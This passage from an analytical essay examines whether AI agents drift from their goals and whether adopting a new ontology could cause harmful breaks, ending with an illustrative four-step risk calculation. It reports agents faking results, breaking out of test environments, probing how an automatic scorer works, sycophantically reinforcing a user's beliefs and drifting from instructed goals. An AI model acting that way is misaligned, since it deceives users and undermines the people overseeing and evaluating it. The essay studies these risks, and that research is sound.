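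Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while a version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually adopted it. Some apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini followed the goal much better once its instructions made clear that it had to reinvest the money already in stocks as well as invest its new budget. Tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of inheriting another agent's record depends heavily on the setting.

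An AI that departs from its instructions can also be returning to its trained values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes coding agents whose instructions put one value in conflict with another, such as efficiency with security. The agents were much more likely to break instructions that went against strongly held values such as security and privacy. If engineers told the grid AI to save money by skipping safety checks, this kind of drift could make the city safer by making the AI less obedient.

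### Whether any of this involved a new ontology

The trading agents' ontology still included stocks, profits and emissions when they drifted from their goals, so those goals had not become undefined the way they would in an ontological crisis. Many of the newer models could identify the correct goal but did not fully follow it.

Qwen's remarks about a new kind of mind are closer to a change of ontology, since they concern what kinds of things exist. But Lu and colleagues think the model was sycophantically reinforcing the user's beliefs. They also found signs of the Assistant Axis in models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, where it promoted helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. The characters a model drifts towards therefore seem to come largely from human writing. A model that had really adopted a new ontology would presumably keep it when asked for a checklist,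 but practical requests tend to bring these models back to the Assistant.

An agent doesn't need a new ontology to act outside its authorised scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that agents in one large attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent can want to know how it will be graded while believing in the same computers, files and rules as its developers.

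Training has produced larger changes, such as the hostility models showed after training on insecure code, but that training didn't teach them a new physics either. The known triggers for the departures described here are conversations, patterns in earlier text, conflicting instructions, training on a narrow task and the pursuit of a score.

### From these models to stronger ones

We have not seen a new ontology cause a break, but this is weak evidence that it won't happen, because hardly any AI has adopted a new ontology. Even if AIs were prone to such breaks, we would expect to have seen few or none so far.

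The absence of observed breaks is very weak evidence that new ontologies don't cause them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI in 10,000 has adopted a new ontology and researchers examine 100 AIs chosen at random. They would have about a 99% chance of finding no such break even if a new ontology always caused one, compared with 100% if it never did.

The models in these experiments also differ from the AIs people worry about. Lu and colleagues used open models that weren't the strongest available, and they turned off reasoning in the one model that could reason before answering. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, which may behave differently from goals learned in training, and they warned that their simulation was too simple to measure drift in the best models. Since then, companies have released much more capable systems.

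The two trading studies suggest that some problems shrink as models improve, but it would be a mistake to extend that trend to a change of ontology. A more capable AI may be better at keeping its goal in mind during a long task, but it is also more likely to discover something that makes the goal hard to interpret. Menon and colleagues add that an agent that resists drift could pursue a harmful goal more steadily and might be harder to correct.

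The record is more useful for predicting which causes will appear first. Every deployed agent has instructions and a growing history of its own actions, and developers train many agents to get high scores. Very few agents are likely to discover a new physics or train for long in a world with different laws. An AI that does will probably have been exposed to these ordinary causes of drift many times already.

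The grid AI could behave strangely on its return without having lost its goal of saving energy. Suppose its notes contain thousands of decisions from the simulation, where it left machines running because energy was free. It might continue the pattern in the city, even though it knows energy is scarce there. Engineers could mistake this for the loss of its goal.

The engineers could start a second copy with the same weights but no notes, and give both the same decisions to make in a safe test. If only the copy with notes wasted energy, the notes would be the likely cause, and clearing them might be enough. If both wasted energy, the weights might have changed, and the engineers could check by comparing the AI with a version saved before it entered the simulation.

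### An estimate in four steps

Anyone who wants a number for the break can build one from the steps of the worry. Let A mean that an AI adopts a new ontology, L that it loses its logic or its goal as a result, E that it stays effective, and H that it then harms people. The chance of all four is

P(A) × P(L | A) × P(E | A, L) × P(H | A, L, E),

where the upright bar means "given that". The table uses two sets of inputs. Both are invented to show how the calculation works, and neither is a forecast.

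| Step | Higher inputs (invented) | Lower inputs (invented) | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a new ontology | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Then loses its logic or goal | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Then stays effective | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Then does harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| All four | 0.0945, about 9% | 0.001, or 0.1% | About 95 |

Most of the disagreement is in the second step, where the inputs differ by a factor of 15. If the person with the lower inputs changed only that one, to 0.3, their result would rise from 0.1% to 1.5%, leaving a gap of about a factor of six. Evidence about this step is therefore the most useful. The number might be high for an AI whose goal is a formula about basic particles, and low for one that keeps using everyday concepts alongside its new physics. An experiment that gave a model a false physics and then checked its goals would provide direct evidence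 about which number to use.

Each step's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, because the steps are correlated. Suppose half of all AIs are strong and half are weak. Of the strong ones, 80% adopt a new ontology, and 90% are effective whether or not they adopt one. None of the weak ones adopts a new ontology, and 10% are effective. Across all AIs, 40% adopt a new ontology. These are all strong, so 90% of them are effective, and the share of all AIs that both adopt a new ontology and are effective is 40% × 90%, or 36%. Multiplying 40% by the overall share of AIs that are effective, which is 50%, would give only 20%.

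The dependence can also work the other way. An AI that has lost its logic will find it much harder to plan, so the usual success rate of AIs would be far too high for the third step. That is why the logic route and the goal route need separate estimates. The higher inputs can be split, again with invented numbers:

- **Goal route:** 0.9 × 0.28 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0945, or about 9%.
- **Logic route:** 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00045, or about 0.05%.

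An AI on the goal route keeps its logic, so the two routes don't overlap and their chances can be added. In this example, proving that no AI could ever lose its logic would remove only about half a percent of the total. Mixing the routes, by combining the 0.3 chance of losing either logic or goal with the 0.05 chance of staying effective without logic, would give about 0.7% instead of 9%. Neither route covers an AI that keeps both its logic and its goal but acts on a false belief, such as the belief that machines need no fuel, so that danger needs its own estimate.

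Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty in such conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, and so prefers to show the whole range of results. Bates concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the example, giving equal weight to the higher and lower input at each step, independently of the other steps, produces 16 possible results with an average of about 2.4%. Ten of them are below that average, and eight are below 0.7%.

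The average risk still matters for some decisions, such as how much a city should spend on a safeguard. The city should multiply the average risk by the damage it expects, since the safeguard would help most in the few combinations where the risk is high.

An estimate also needs to specify how many AIs it covers. If each of 1,000 AIs had an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful break, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. If all 1,000 were copies of one model that would break under the same conditions, the chance could stay near 0.1%, but a break would affect every copy at once.
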